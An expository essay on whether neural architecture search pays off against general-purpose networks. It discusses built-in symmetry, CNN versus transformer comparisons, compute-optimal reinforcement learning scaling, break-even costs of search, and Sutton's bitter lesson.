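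The *transformer*, now the most widely used general-purpose architecture, is more flexible from the start. It divides its input into pieces called tokens, and a mechanism called *attention* computes how much each token should draw on every other. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested which symmetries a small transformer can learn through *data augmentation*, which means training on transformed examples, when the number of those examples is limited. The transformer had two blocks and classified three-dimensional shapes given as sets of points.

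The transformer learned most easily that moving or resizing a shape does not change its class. It needed more augmented copies to learn the same for rotations and reflections on ModelNet10, a collection of everyday objects, and combinations such as rotating and moving a shape at once were harder still. Transformations that distort angles were the hardest. On a set of artificial shapes whose classes stay the same under such distortions, the transformer was less accurate than it was for the other symmetries, even with many augmented copies.

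Some of the learned symmetries extended beyond the training data. When the transformer was trained on only small movements or rotations, it still recognised many shapes after larger ones. Its accuracy on rotated shapes was only slightly below that of PointNet, a network with modules for aligning points.

Attention explains part of this. Before normalization, the attention score between two points xᵢ and xⱼ has the form

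score = xᵢᵀ B xⱼ / √d

where training sets the matrix B and d is the length of each vector. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, which a rotation leaves unchanged. Training therefore has to find one simple matrix to make attention ignore rotations. In transformers trained with 16 rotated copies of each shape, Santos-Escriche and colleagues found attention patterns that stayed nearly the same as a shape turned.

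How hard it is to learn a structure therefore depends on how easily the architecture can express it. These transformers also had some structure built in, since they had no information about the order of the points and so ignored it automatically.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

The best-known case of learned structure replacing built-in structure is the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its tokens are square patches of an image, and it has to learn how their positions relate. According to *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), it overtook ResNet, a standard convolutional network, only as the set of images for *pretraining* (general training before the final task) grew. *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?* (2026) reports that in the same experiments, hybrid networks, which fed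 convolutional features into a transformer, did better on smaller data sets, but their advantage vanished on larger ones. It also reports that some attention heads in the pure transformer had learned to attend only to nearby patches, apparently serving the same function as early convolutional layers.

After training vision transformers on up to 300 million images, Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive biases" (quoted in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper*, 2025). A later version needed much less data, but it learned partly by imitating a convolutional network, so some of its knowledge of images came from that network's built-in structure.

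This history looked less one-sided within a few years. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a purely convolutional network that competed well with the leading vision transformers. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues pretrained an older convolutional design, NFNet, on about 4 billion labelled images. They compared its ImageNet accuracy with published results for transformers trained on a similar collection of 3 billion images.

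| Network | Type | Pretraining, in TPU-v4 core hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The transformers' training times are estimates, and NFNet's design suits this type of Google chip particularly well. Still, the results are so close that much of the transformers' early lead probably came from more training computation and from the weakness of the convolutional networks they were compared with. Smith and colleagues see this as support for the bitter lesson, because computation and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs.

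Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 show no general winner between convolutional networks and transformers. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), a ConvNeXt, which is a convolutional network, beat a vision transformer on three collections of adult chest X-rays. *NeXt2Former-CD* (2026) reports a similar result for finding changes between satellite images, where a ConvNeXt scored 0.852 and the best transformer 0.833. Both studies used networks from the DINOv3 family, whose ConvNeXt versions Meta had trained to imitate a very large transformer. The results therefore show that convolution is still useful, but not that a convolutional network would have learned equally good features without imitating a transformer.

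Pretraining can also distort such comparisons in the other direction. Transformers usually gain more from pretraining, so studies that do not control for it can find a false advantage for convolutional networks, according to *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026). The remaining difference is clearest when training is short. *Neural Networks for Predicting Permeability Tensors of 2D Porous Media* (2025) found that, when predicting how fluid flows through porous material, convolutional networks converged faster than transformers, which needed much longer training. An agent that starts with random weights and has few environment steps is closer to this case than to pretraining on billions of images.

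### Does symmetry still help at large scale?

Many physical problems have an exact and well-known symmetry. If a scene of falling blocks is rotated, the blocks' later positions rotate in the same way. A network f is *equivariant* to a transformation g if it guarantees this:

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary transformer with a version that is equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in space. Both had to predict the motion of simulated rigid objects as they collided. The two designs were otherwise as similar as possible, and both had some knowledge built in, such as the fact that the objects do not bend.

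With practically unlimited data, the equivariant transformer had about half the error of the ordinary one at every computing budget tested, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The fitted curves were

ordinary: error = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: error = 0.14 / C^0.236

where C is the number of operations. The exponents are too close to tell apart, so there is no sign that the ordinary transformer was catching up. On its curve, halving the error takes 2^(1/0.268), or about 13, times as much computation. That is roughly the price of learning the symmetry in this problem.

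In practice, the equivariant network's advantage may be smaller, because it used the hardware less efficiently. Two networks with the same theoretical number of operations could differ tenfold in actual training time, which could cancel most of a thirteenfold advantage until somebody writes faster code for equivariant networks.

The gap grew much wider when data were scarce, but data augmentation closed it. An ordinary transformer trained on the same scenes thousands of times, with new random rotations and shifts each time, needed no more original data than the equivariant one. Augmentation did not help when every scene was new, so it made up for missing data but did not remove the difference in computation. Brehmer and colleagues stress that they studied one problem, using about a million times less computation than the largest language models of the time.

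Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) studied a different problem in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*: predicting the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. They trained networks on up to 34 million examples and found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grew with scale. The last two columns below follow from their fitted exponents.

| Network | Built-in geometry | Computation needed to halve the error | Examples needed to halve the error |
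|---|---|---|---|
| Basic message-passing network | No rotational symmetry | 132 times | 9.4 times |
| EGNN variant | Rotational symmetry, simple vectors | 55 times | 5.9 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 15 times | 4.0 times |
| eSEN | Rotational symmetry, detailed geometric features | 5.6 times | 2.5 times |

(The last column applies when the amount of data is the main limit.)

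Augmentation did not change this pattern. When each training example came with five rotated copies, the basic network used six times the computation and improved at the same rate as before. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude from this that designers should not rely on a network to learn a basic symmetry, especially at large scale.

The conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports, because the four networks differ in more than symmetry. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh gave eSEN more detailed geometric features, its error fell faster as computation increased, even though both versions had exact rotational symmetry. Some of the advantage must therefore come from the features. The comparison also leaves out the transformer, the most general-purpose design, because transformers trained unstably on this task.

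Practice has moved partly away from built-in symmetry. Santos-Escriche and colleagues note that AlphaFold 3, the protein-structure program, no longer uses the equivariant architecture of AlphaFold 2 and relies on data augmentation instead. Strong results evidently do not always require built-in symmetry, even if it would reduce the computation.

### Built-in symmetry in reinforcement learning

A symmetry of a reinforcement learning task usually involves actions as well as states. In the cart-pole task, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. If s̃ is the mirror image of state s, then

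Q(s, left) = Q(s̃, right)

An ordinary network has to learn both sides of this equation from experience. In 2020, Elise van der Pol and colleagues introduced *MDP homomorphic networks*, whose layers guarantee that such equations hold for a given set of reflections or rotations. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of an environment.) A numerical procedure constructs the layers, so designers have to specify the symmetry but don't have to work out the weight sharing by hand. These networks learned faster than ordinary ones on cart-pole, a grid world and the video game Pong.

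Later work applied the idea to robot arms, where experience is much harder to collect. If a camera looks straight down at a table, rotating the objects should rotate the best grasp with them. Dian Wang and colleagues built this symmetry into Q-learning and SAC in 2022 and greatly reduced the number of steps needed in simulation. They also trained a physical arm to perform several tasks from its own experience alone in no more than an hour or two.

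Data augmentation can give some of the same benefit without a new architecture. An agent can add the mirror image of every stored step to its replay buffer without taking more steps in the environment. However, it needs extra updates to learn from the copies, and its network may still treat the two sides slightly differently.

#### When the symmetry is only approximate

Real machines are rarely perfectly symmetric. One motor may be weaker than its twin, or the floor may slope. Santos-Escriche and colleagues say that noise and the rounding of continuous quantities can also make an exactly symmetric network too restrictive.

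Building a symmetry into a network can cause errors when the problem is only approximately symmetric. Suppose a cart moves symmetrically but the rewards for mirrored steps differ by up to δ. The true values of mirrored state-action pairs can then differ by up to δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. A symmetric network must give both pairs the same value, so it is wrong about at least one by at least half the difference. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the values can differ by 1, which makes an error of at least 0.5 in one of them unavoidable. More experience cannot remove this error, but it only does harm if it changes which action looks best. With little experience, it may still be smaller than the errors of an unconstrained network, which has to learn each side separately.

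One remedy is to encourage the symmetry without requiring it. In 2021, Marc Finzi and colleagues proposed adding an unconstrained path beside each symmetric layer, with a penalty that keeps this path weak unless it helps fit the data. On simulated walking robots, where contact forces and a preferred direction of travel break the exact symmetry, agents with these layers did better than standard agents.

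A built-in symmetry can help even when it matches the problem imperfectly. In later work, Dian Wang and colleagues gave networks rotational symmetry although the camera viewed the table at an angle, so rotating the objects did not simply rotate the picture. The constraint still improved learning. It hurt learning when it forced the network to give the same answer in situations that needed different ones. Designers therefore need to know which differences matter for the task, but they lack this knowledge when the problem's structure is unknown.

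### Trading computation for environment steps

If nobody knows which symmetry to build in, a fixed network can still learn from fewer environment steps by using more computation, either for more updates per step or for more weights. Until recently, there was little systematic evidence on how to divide computation between the two. In their survey of scaling, Ma and colleagues found very few such studies for reinforcement learning. In one of them, Hilton and colleagues (2023) found that performance, measured on a suitable scale, follows a power law in network size and experience.

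Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, measured the trade-off on simulated robots. On four of their 17 tasks, they varied the critic's width, the number of updates per environment step, and the batch size (the number of stored steps the agent averages over in one update) together. The width ranged from 128 or 256 units per layer to as many as 4,096. Most of the experiments used BRO, a network with residual paths and layer normalization, and they also used SimbaV2 on two tasks.

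#### Why batch size depends on the network

Fu and colleagues found that the largest useful batch for Q-learning methods depends on the size of the network, whereas in supervised learning it mostly does not. Larger batches reduced the error on stored experience for every network, but they increased the error on new experience in small networks.

This happens because the targets are poor. A small network has to use the same features for many different situations, so an update that improves one estimate can make others worse, and those estimates become the targets for later updates. A large batch gives a more precise gradient, so it moves the network more directly toward the poor targets.

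To test this explanation, Fu and colleagues trained a second critic only to imitate the main critic's targets, with no influence on the agent. When the main critic was small, even a much larger second critic predicted new experience badly. When the main critic was large, a smaller second critic could match its targets quite well. The quality of the targets therefore mattered more than the size of the network that learned from them.

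#### The fitted relations

Let U be the number of updates per environment step and N the number of weights in the critic. Widening a dense network increases N roughly with the square of the width. The best batch size approximately follows

batch size = A / [U^p × (1 + k / N^q)]

so it rises with N toward a limit and falls as U increases. The number of environment steps that an agent needs to reach a chosen return is

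steps = D_min + (a/U)^α + (b/N)^β

and the computation is proportional to U × N × steps. All the other letters are positive constants that Fu and colleagues fitted to their results, separately for each task or group of tasks. The second formula says that extra updates and extra weights both save experience, with diminishing returns, and that neither can bring the total below D_min.

For a humanoid robot that learns to crawl, the fitted relation is

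steps = 51,100 × [1 + (259,000/U)^0.15 + (17,000,000/N)^0.75]

for a normalised return of 780 out of 1,000. The table applies both relations to four settings.

| Updates per step | Weights | Batch size | Environment steps | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 million | 270 | 637,000 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 million | 180 | 575,000 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 8 million | 790 | 472,000 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 8 million | 520 | 410,000 | 10.3 |

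Quadrupling the number of weights reduces the steps needed by 26%, while quadrupling the number of updates reduces them by only 10% and takes more computation. Doing both reduces them by 36%. For a robot that acts 20 times a second, that would shorten the experience needed from 8.8 hours to 5.7 but take ten times the computation. The true increase in computation is higher because the formula ignores batch size, on the grounds that a processor can handle a batch in parallel.

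The small saving from extra updates alone is uncertain. Across the four tasks with the fullest data, the step formula was off by 10% on average at the settings used to fit it, and by 18% when Fu and colleagues extended it to larger networks or more updates. The batch-size rule was off by 49%, but this did little harm because using a batch between half and twice the predicted size raised the number of steps by only about 16% to 22%.

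The best division of computation also changes from task to task. When the same robot learns to stand, going from one update per step to four reduces the predicted total from 478,000 steps to 403,000, but going from four to 16 saves only about 2,000 more. Fu and colleagues recommend enlarging the network and raising the number of updates slightly as a starting point. In their tests at equal computation, increasing only the number of updates required 26% more steps on average than following the fitted balance, and increasing only the network size required 11% more.

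The crawling formula also gives a rough estimate of how much computation could replace built-in structure. A humanoid is nearly symmetric between left and right. In the ideal case, building in that symmetry might double what the network learns from each step and so halve the 637,000 steps. According to the formula, the fixed network could save as many steps with the least computation by using about 20 million weights and 14 updates per step, which takes about 70 times the original computation. Fu and colleagues did not test symmetric networks, and a symmetry may save much less than half in practice. But 70 times the computation can still be practical on one small simulated task, and no one has to know the robot's symmetry to use the fixed network.

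## Whether different problems need different architectures

The EVOM search used 33.6 million environment steps, which is a lot for a task that takes 5 million steps to train. It would be worthwhile if the resulting architecture then sped up training on a hundred other tasks. The case for search therefore depends on how many problems can share an architecture, since each problem that needs its own requires another search.

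### The break-even point

Suppose that a search takes S environment steps, and that the architecture it finds needs Δ fewer steps per task to reach a required return than the network people would otherwise have used. After N tasks the net saving is N × Δ − S, so the search breaks even at

N = S / Δ

In a hypothetical example where S is EVOM's 33.6 million steps and Δ is 3 million, S/Δ is 11.2, so it takes twelve tasks for the search to save more steps than it used.

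Δ is an average over all the tasks that use the architecture. If the architecture saves 3 million steps on half of them and nothing on the rest, the average is 1.5 million and the search breaks even at the 23rd task. If it adds 3 million steps on the other half, the average is zero and the search never breaks even. Someone who trains five seeds per task and saves 3 million steps on each seed saves 15 million steps per task and breaks even at the third task.

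If every task needs its own search, each search has to save more than S steps on a single task. If the ordinary network learns a task in 5 million steps, a search cannot save 33.6 million steps on it. The search would then need some other justification, such as a higher final return than the ordinary network ever reaches.

For some language model searches, reusing the resulting architecture has avoided more carbon emissions than the search produced. Patterson and colleagues note in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that developers usually search once per problem domain and search space, not once per trained model. The Evolved Transformer came from a search on translation, and Google reused it in a chatbot called Meena. They estimate that this reuse avoided 48.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 15 times the emissions of the search.

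In *Primer*, So, Mańke and colleagues (2021) searched for a transformer that learns language with less computation. They tested about 25,000 designs for an average of 1.1 hours each on a Google TPU v2 chip, then retrained the best 100 for a day each, for a total of roughly 30,000 chip-hours. At 1.9 billion weights, the resulting architecture matched an ordinary transformer's performance with a third of the training computation. At that rate, using it for one training run that would otherwise take 45,000 chip-hours saves as much computation as the whole search used.

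Training a large language model takes so much more computation than an architecture search that the resulting architecture can save as much computation as the search used in a single training run. In EVOM, the search took much more computation than training an agent. An architecture for agents of that size has to be reused many more times to save as much as the search used, so it matters more whether the architecture transfers.

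### Molecules, proteins and English text

The most direct test of transfer comes from supervised learning. Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, ran Karpathy's autoresearch loop on three kinds of sequence: English web text, proteins, and SMILES strings, a notation that spells out a molecule as a line of characters. The starting point was always the same small transformer, and each training run lasted five minutes on one graphics processor. The study compared four conditions:

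- *Full search*: a language-model agent, running on GPT-5.4, could change both the architecture and the training recipe.
- *Recipe only*: the same agent could change learning rates, batch size and similar settings, but not the architecture.
- *Random architectures*: a program drew designs at random and trained them with the default recipe.
- *Default*: the starting network, unchanged.

Wijaya ran three to five searches per condition, each with about 100 experiments, for a total of 3,106 training runs. The score is the average number of bits the trained model uses to encode one byte of unseen data, so lower is better. The table shows how much each kind of search improved on the default. The last column is the full search's gain minus the recipe-only gain.

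| Sequence | Distinct symbols | Gain, recipe only | Gain, full search | Share due to architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | About 8,000 | 0.006 | 0.030 | 81% |
| Molecule strings | 37 | 0.015 | 0.010 | −51% |
| Proteins | 24 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 94% (not significant) |

Most of the gain on English text came from changes to the architecture, but on molecule strings the agent achieved 151% of the full search's gain when it could change only the training recipe. Wijaya's explanation is that the default architecture was already close to the best for such short and regular strings, so experiments on it used up runs that could have gone to the recipe. The final scores of the two molecule searches did not differ significantly, but the recipe-only agent improved significantly faster.

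The full searches also produced different designs for different kinds of data. Networks for molecules tended to be shallow and wide. In networks for English, all the attention heads shared one set of keys and values, which saves memory. A statistical test confirmed that designs for the same kind of data were more alike than expected by chance.

The agent found a different architecture for each of three kinds of sequence, but Wijaya concludes that the data did not require these differences and that they came from what the agent happened to try first. Wijaya trained the best architecture for each kind of sequence on the other two and also classified 41 individual changes that the agent had made. All 41 transferred with a loss of less than 1%.

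The 1% threshold is generous, however, because the gains were small. On proteins, the scores of all the conditions lay within 0.3% of one another, so a design could lose its entire advantage and still count as transferring. The best protein architecture did 0.80% worse on English than the best English one, a loss of about 0.009 bits, or 30% of the full search's gain on English. The most convincing evidence of transfer comes from English, where architecture mattered most and a poor match would have been easiest to detect. The best molecule architecture did very slightly better there than the best English one.

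Scale also limits these results, because the models had about 8.6 million weights and larger ones might benefit more from specialised designs. To check how well five-minute runs rank architectures, Wijaya trained 20 of them on molecules for both five minutes and two hours. The rank correlation was 0.54, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Short runs can therefore identify large improvements but may misorder similar designs, and most differences in the transfer test were tiny. All three problems also consist of predicting the next symbol in a sequence, which is what transformers were designed for.

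### Tasks on which a standard image network does badly

*NAS-Bench-360* (Tu, Khodak and colleagues, 2021) uses ten tasks that differ much more. It compares searched architectures with Wide ResNet, a standard convolutional network for photographs, and with networks that experts designed for each task. The table gives the errors on five of the tasks. Some of the figures come from a later summary by Jeong and colleagues.

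| Task | Wide ResNet | Wide ResNet with tuned recipe | Search (a DARTS variant) | Expert design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 100 classes | 23.4% | 23.4% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| Photographs projected onto a sphere | 85.8% | 75.5% | 48.2% | 67.4% |
| Fluid flow (relative error) | 0.073 | 0.066 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Sound events (1 − average precision) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Hand gestures from muscle signals | 6.8% | 7.3% | 17.7% | 8.7% |

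Wide ResNet's error on fluid flow was nine times that of the expert design. Tu and colleagues tuned its training recipe with as much computation as the DARTS variant used in total, but the error hardly changed, so a poor recipe does not explain the gap. For these problems, changing the architecture reduced error far more than tuning the standard network's training did.

But the standard network also had the lowest error in the table on muscle signals, where the searched architecture's error was 2.6 times as high. Over all ten tasks, the DARTS variant improved on Wide ResNet by a median of about 15%. DenseNAS, a search method that needs less computing power, improved on it by less than 3%. Tu and colleagues therefore advise people with little computing power to use the standard network. Even when a problem needs a different architecture, a given search may not be able to find it.

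They also tested Perceiver IO, a general-purpose network meant for many kinds of input. Its error was 70% on the photographs, 22% on the muscle signals and 0.24 on fluid flow, far worse than Wide ResNet on all three. Perceiver IO had no pretraining, and the ten data sets contained between about 1,000 and 1 million examples. Its poor results fit the earlier evidence that flexible networks need more data to make up for the structure they lack.

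Tu and colleagues also trained all 15,625 architectures in a small search space on the muscle signals and on fluid flow. Earlier work had trained the same architectures on several collections of photographs and found nearly the same ranking on each. That ranking was unrelated to the rankings on the two new tasks. Each architecture was trained only once on each new task, so noise may have hidden a weak relation. The rankings also do not show how much a user would lose by keeping the best design for photographs, and the break-even point depends on that loss.

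All five tasks in the table present their data as a two-dimensional grid of numbers, so the input format does not show which architecture a problem needs. A sphere flattened into a rectangle has the same format as an ordinary picture, but shapes near the poles are stretched, so the same pattern looks different in different places. Someone who knows where the data came from could plan for this. When nobody knows, the obvious approach is to measure several designs, which worked well for AgentNAS on most of its tasks.

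### From Atari to Procgen

In reinforcement learning, a standard network also failed on new problems. For years, most agents for Atari games used a small convolutional network from 2015, often called Nature-CNN after the journal that published it. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced the 16 Procgen games and trained PPO agents on them for 200 million steps with four networks: Nature-CNN and versions of IMPALA-CNN with one, two and four times the usual number of filters.

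Nature-CNN "almost completely fails to train" on Procgen, while IMPALA-CNN learned well. Wider versions of IMPALA-CNN needed fewer steps and did better on levels they had not seen. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already found the same advantage for IMPALA-CNN on a single game, CoinRun. Cobbe and colleagues gave Nature-CNN the learning rate of the smallest IMPALA-CNN, so a better rate might have helped it somewhat, but they tried other settings and found no obvious gains.

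Atari agents see nearly the same situations repeatedly, whereas Procgen generates new levels with different layouts and graphics. The older network was apparently too small for that variety. This doesn't show that Procgen needed its own architecture, because IMPALA-CNN came from earlier work on other games and the same design served all 16 Procgen games, although some gained more from extra width than others. Miao and colleagues also searched for one cell that would suit every Procgen game, which spreads the computation for the search over 16 tasks.

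IMPALA-style networks have since become the standard for image-based agents, according to *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026). The study found that they have a weakness with larger images, because the list of features the network passes on grows with the resolution. A variant called Impoola keeps the list the same length by averaging each feature over the whole image. This small change to a shared design does not depend on which game the agent plays.

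### Adapting SimBa to images

SimBa and SimbaV2 worked across dozens of robot-control tasks, but those agents received joint positions and speeds as lists of numbers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *V-Simba*, wanted the same stability for agents that see only camera images. They argue that SimBa "lacks a suitable inductive bias for visual data", and that normalizing every layer at full image resolution would take too much computation. They redesigned the first part of the network by hand:

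1. A convolution and a pooling step shrink the input, three frames of 84 by 84 pixels, to a grid of 21 by 21.
2. Two blocks of convolutions process the grid. Some of these are *pointwise* convolutions, which combine the features at one position without looking at its neighbours and are therefore cheap.
3. The result, a list of 800 numbers, goes to an actor and a critic built from residual blocks like SimBa's.

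The design kept SimBa's normalization layers and residual paths, along with SimbaV2's reward scaling and its critic that predicts a distribution of returns. It replaced SimbaV2's stricter control of weight size with a simple penalty on large weights.

With one set of hyperparameters and five seeds per task, V-Simba matched or beat the leading methods on 29 tasks, which included walking robots, a robot arm and a many-jointed hand. It did about as well as MR.Q on the walking robots. It was smaller and faster than DrQ-v2, the usual starting point for control from images, with 5.0 million weights against 7.2 million and 4.8 hours against 5.4 for a million steps. Part of its lead over DrQ-v2 may come from the learning method, since V-Simba uses SAC and DrQ-v2 uses DDPG. But V-Simba still learned much faster on the one task where Kim and colleagues gave both networks the same method, in which a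 simulated dog learns to stand.

On the dog task, an agent with IMPALA-CNN's image encoder did worse than one with V-Simba, and the encoder's weights and gradients grew out of control. The standard network for Procgen was therefore a poor choice here, although one task is weak evidence, and the learning method differed from PPO, which most Procgen agents use.

Removing any one of V-Simba's stabilising parts lowered the average score from 0.549 to between 0.492 and 0.526. These tests used three seeds, and the uncertainty of each average was 0.06 or more, so they cannot show which part matters most. None of the tests removed the convolutions, so the claim that images need a different architecture rests more on general experience with convolution than on this experiment.

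V-Simba suggests that a change in the type of input can require a new architecture, while a change of task within that type often does not. Its designers knew from the start that the input would be camera images, and their one redesign served 29 tasks, so N in the break-even formula was 29 before anyone else used the network. But the input type is not always a reliable guide, since the standard network for grids failed on the gridded data in the fluid-flow and sphere tasks.

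### The hidden cost of human design

An advocate of search can object that the comparison so far is unfair because it counts every candidate the search tries, but not the years of trial and error it took people to find SimBa, IMPALA-CNN and the transformer. That trial and error was also a search, though nobody recorded how much work it took.

Developing a language model can take far more computation than its final training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the Allen Institute for AI used 8.34 million GPU-hours to build its Olmo 3 models. Experiments, failed runs and other development took 6.85 million of those hours, or 82%. That is 4.6 hours of development for every hour of final training, not far below EVOM's ratio of 6.7 for search to final training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026)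 estimates that final runs took only 9.6% of such spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax.

Only part of this money went toward finding architectures. Olmo 3 is an ordinary dense transformer, and in the stage with the highest share of development (97.5%), the team mostly compared mixtures of training data. The company figures also include synthetic data and models that were never released. They show that people experiment a great deal before a final run, but they give only a loose upper limit on the cost of designing an architecture by hand.

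The objection has more force for some decisions than for others. Let H be the cost of the human work behind a general-purpose network. If a search could start from nothing and replace that work, the break-even point would fall to

N = (S − H) / Δ

and with H larger than S, the search would be ahead from the first task. But someone who is choosing a network for a new robot today can download SimBa. H is already spent and will not come back if they search instead, so their break-even point is still S / Δ.

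Most searches also depend on the same human work. In the search space that So and colleagues used for Primer, 78% of random programs the same length as a transformer broke down within five minutes of training. They had to start from copies of the transformer, so the search relied on the work that went into inventing it. EVOM and AgentNAS rely on language models that learned from published designs. In these cases, the human work, H, is on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Searches also involve hidden effort, such as failed attempts and the time spent building the search space.

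Reusing a known design also seems to reduce experimentation. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) broke down the computation used to develop Moshi, a speech model. Final training runs made up between 0.9% and 15.5% of the total, depending on the part of the system and the stage of training. The share was much higher for the language model, the most standard part, than for most of the newer parts. This is only one project, but the pattern is what we would expect if earlier users of a design had already made most of the mistakes.

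H matters most for a problem that no existing network handles well, because people then have to experiment too. For such a problem, the useful comparison is between all the resources used by a program's search and all those used by a new round of human trial and error. Patterson and colleagues could not make that comparison for the Evolved Transformer, because published papers rarely, if ever, report the resources used to develop hand-made designs.

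## What the bitter lesson implies for architecture search

Clune cites Richard Sutton's bitter lesson in favour of architecture search, but advocates of a single general-purpose network can cite it against such searches. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) never discusses architecture search, and different passages support each side.

### The argument from cheaper computation

Sutton claims that general methods that use computation have been the most effective in 70 years of AI research, by a large margin. His first example is chess, where the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, when programs combined search with a value function learned from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems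 that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed features such as edge detectors.

Sutton draws four observations from this history:

1. AI researchers often give their systems human knowledge of the problem.
2. At first this improves results every time, and the researchers enjoy doing it.
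3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search and learning.

The explanation for the bitter lesson is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Its price hardly changes during a single research project, so adding knowledge looks like the best way to improve a system. Over a longer period, far more computation becomes available. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton assumes that computing power doubles every 18 months, or grows about a hundredfold in ten years. By the rough estimate given earlier for a crawling humanoid, a fixed network might need 70 times the computation of the original run to save as many environment steps as built-in left-right symmetry. At Sutton's rate, that much computation would cost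 as much in about nine years as the original run costs today.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that this rate will last. In *A Better Lesson*, a reply written a week after the essay, he cites computer architects who report that the doubling time for a single chip is moving from one year to 20. If it reached 20 years, the humanoid's designers would have to wait more than 120 years. The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen also expects a slowdown, but guesses that advances such as specialised hardware and three-dimensional chips could still bring a millionfold improvement over the next few decades. If that took 30 years, it would match Sutton's rate.

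Nielsen's more damaging objection is that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. Someone who has to control a chemical plant next year learns little from a claim about the long run. The chess example also looks less clear on closer inspection. Kasparov's opponent, Deep Blue, examined about 200 million positions per second, but it evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's method, run on 1997 computers, would have lost badly to this hybrid.

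The third observation, that built-in knowledge eventually holds progress back, matters most for architecture, and the evidence on it is mixed. The early advantage of convolutional networks over vision transformers disappeared with enough data. However, the equivariant transformer of Brehmer and colleagues kept its advantage at every computing budget they tested, and cheaper computation would benefit both it and the network they compared it with. One difference between these cases is whether the built-in assumption is true. The laws governing colliding blocks are the same in every direction, so the constraint excludes only wrong answers. Building in a symmetry that holds only approximately causes an error that no amount of training can remove. A reader commenting on Brooks said the difficulty is finding constraints that rule out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones. This is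 hard when nobody knows the problem's structure.

### Two conclusions from one essay

Toward the end of the essay, Sutton writes that the search for good approximations "should be by our methods, not by us". The argument for architecture search extends this to the layout of networks:

1. In the long run, methods that improve with more computation beat human design.
2. People still design most architectures.
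3. Architecture search replaces that work with a method that improves with more computation.
4. Architecture search will therefore win in the long run.

The opposing argument starts from the same premise:

1. In the long run, methods that improve with more computation beat human design.
2. A search space is a human design, because people choose the operations and how they may be combined.
3. A single general-purpose network can turn extra computation into better performance without those choices.
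4. Computation is therefore better spent on training that network than on searching.

"The Bitter Lesson" names search as one of the two methods that scale, but its examples are mainly of programs looking ahead through possible moves in a game. That is very different from training thousands of networks, so the essay does not settle whether its argument supports architecture search.

Sutton's remarks on built-in structure are also inconsistent. He writes approvingly that modern vision networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariances, but a few paragraphs later he lists space and symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in. Convolution builds in both, since it assumes a simple spatial structure and its shared weights impose a symmetry. Brooks's first objection is that people designed convolution so that networks would not have to learn that an object can appear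 anywhere in a picture. He predicted that learning this from data would raise the computation required by many orders of magnitude.

That prediction has not held up well. In the comparison by Smith and colleagues, vision transformers reached about the same accuracy as a convolutional network with similar pretraining computation. Transformers also have some built-in structure, since they apply the same weights to every patch of an image. Sutton's two remarks are easiest to reconcile if convolution contains much less knowledge than the features it replaced.

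Sutton has since taken a stricter position. According to a Chinese news report on a talk he gave in July 2026 (Hu, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*), he described even three-dimensional space and the laws of physics as features of one particular world, and said an agent should discover them for itself. By that standard, a search space made of convolutional cells has too much knowledge built in.

### Does architecture search improve with more computation?

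The bitter lesson favors architecture search only if the search keeps finding better designs as computation grows, and many existing searches do not. Tu and colleagues trained all 15,625 architectures in one search space. After that, more computation could make the scores more reliable but could not find a better design in that space. Larger spaces postpone this limit, but returns still diminish. If a search samples designs at random and their measured scores are normally distributed, testing 33,600 designs instead of 336 raises the winner's expected lead over the average design by only about 40%. Methods that build on earlier designs can do better if the space contains better designs.

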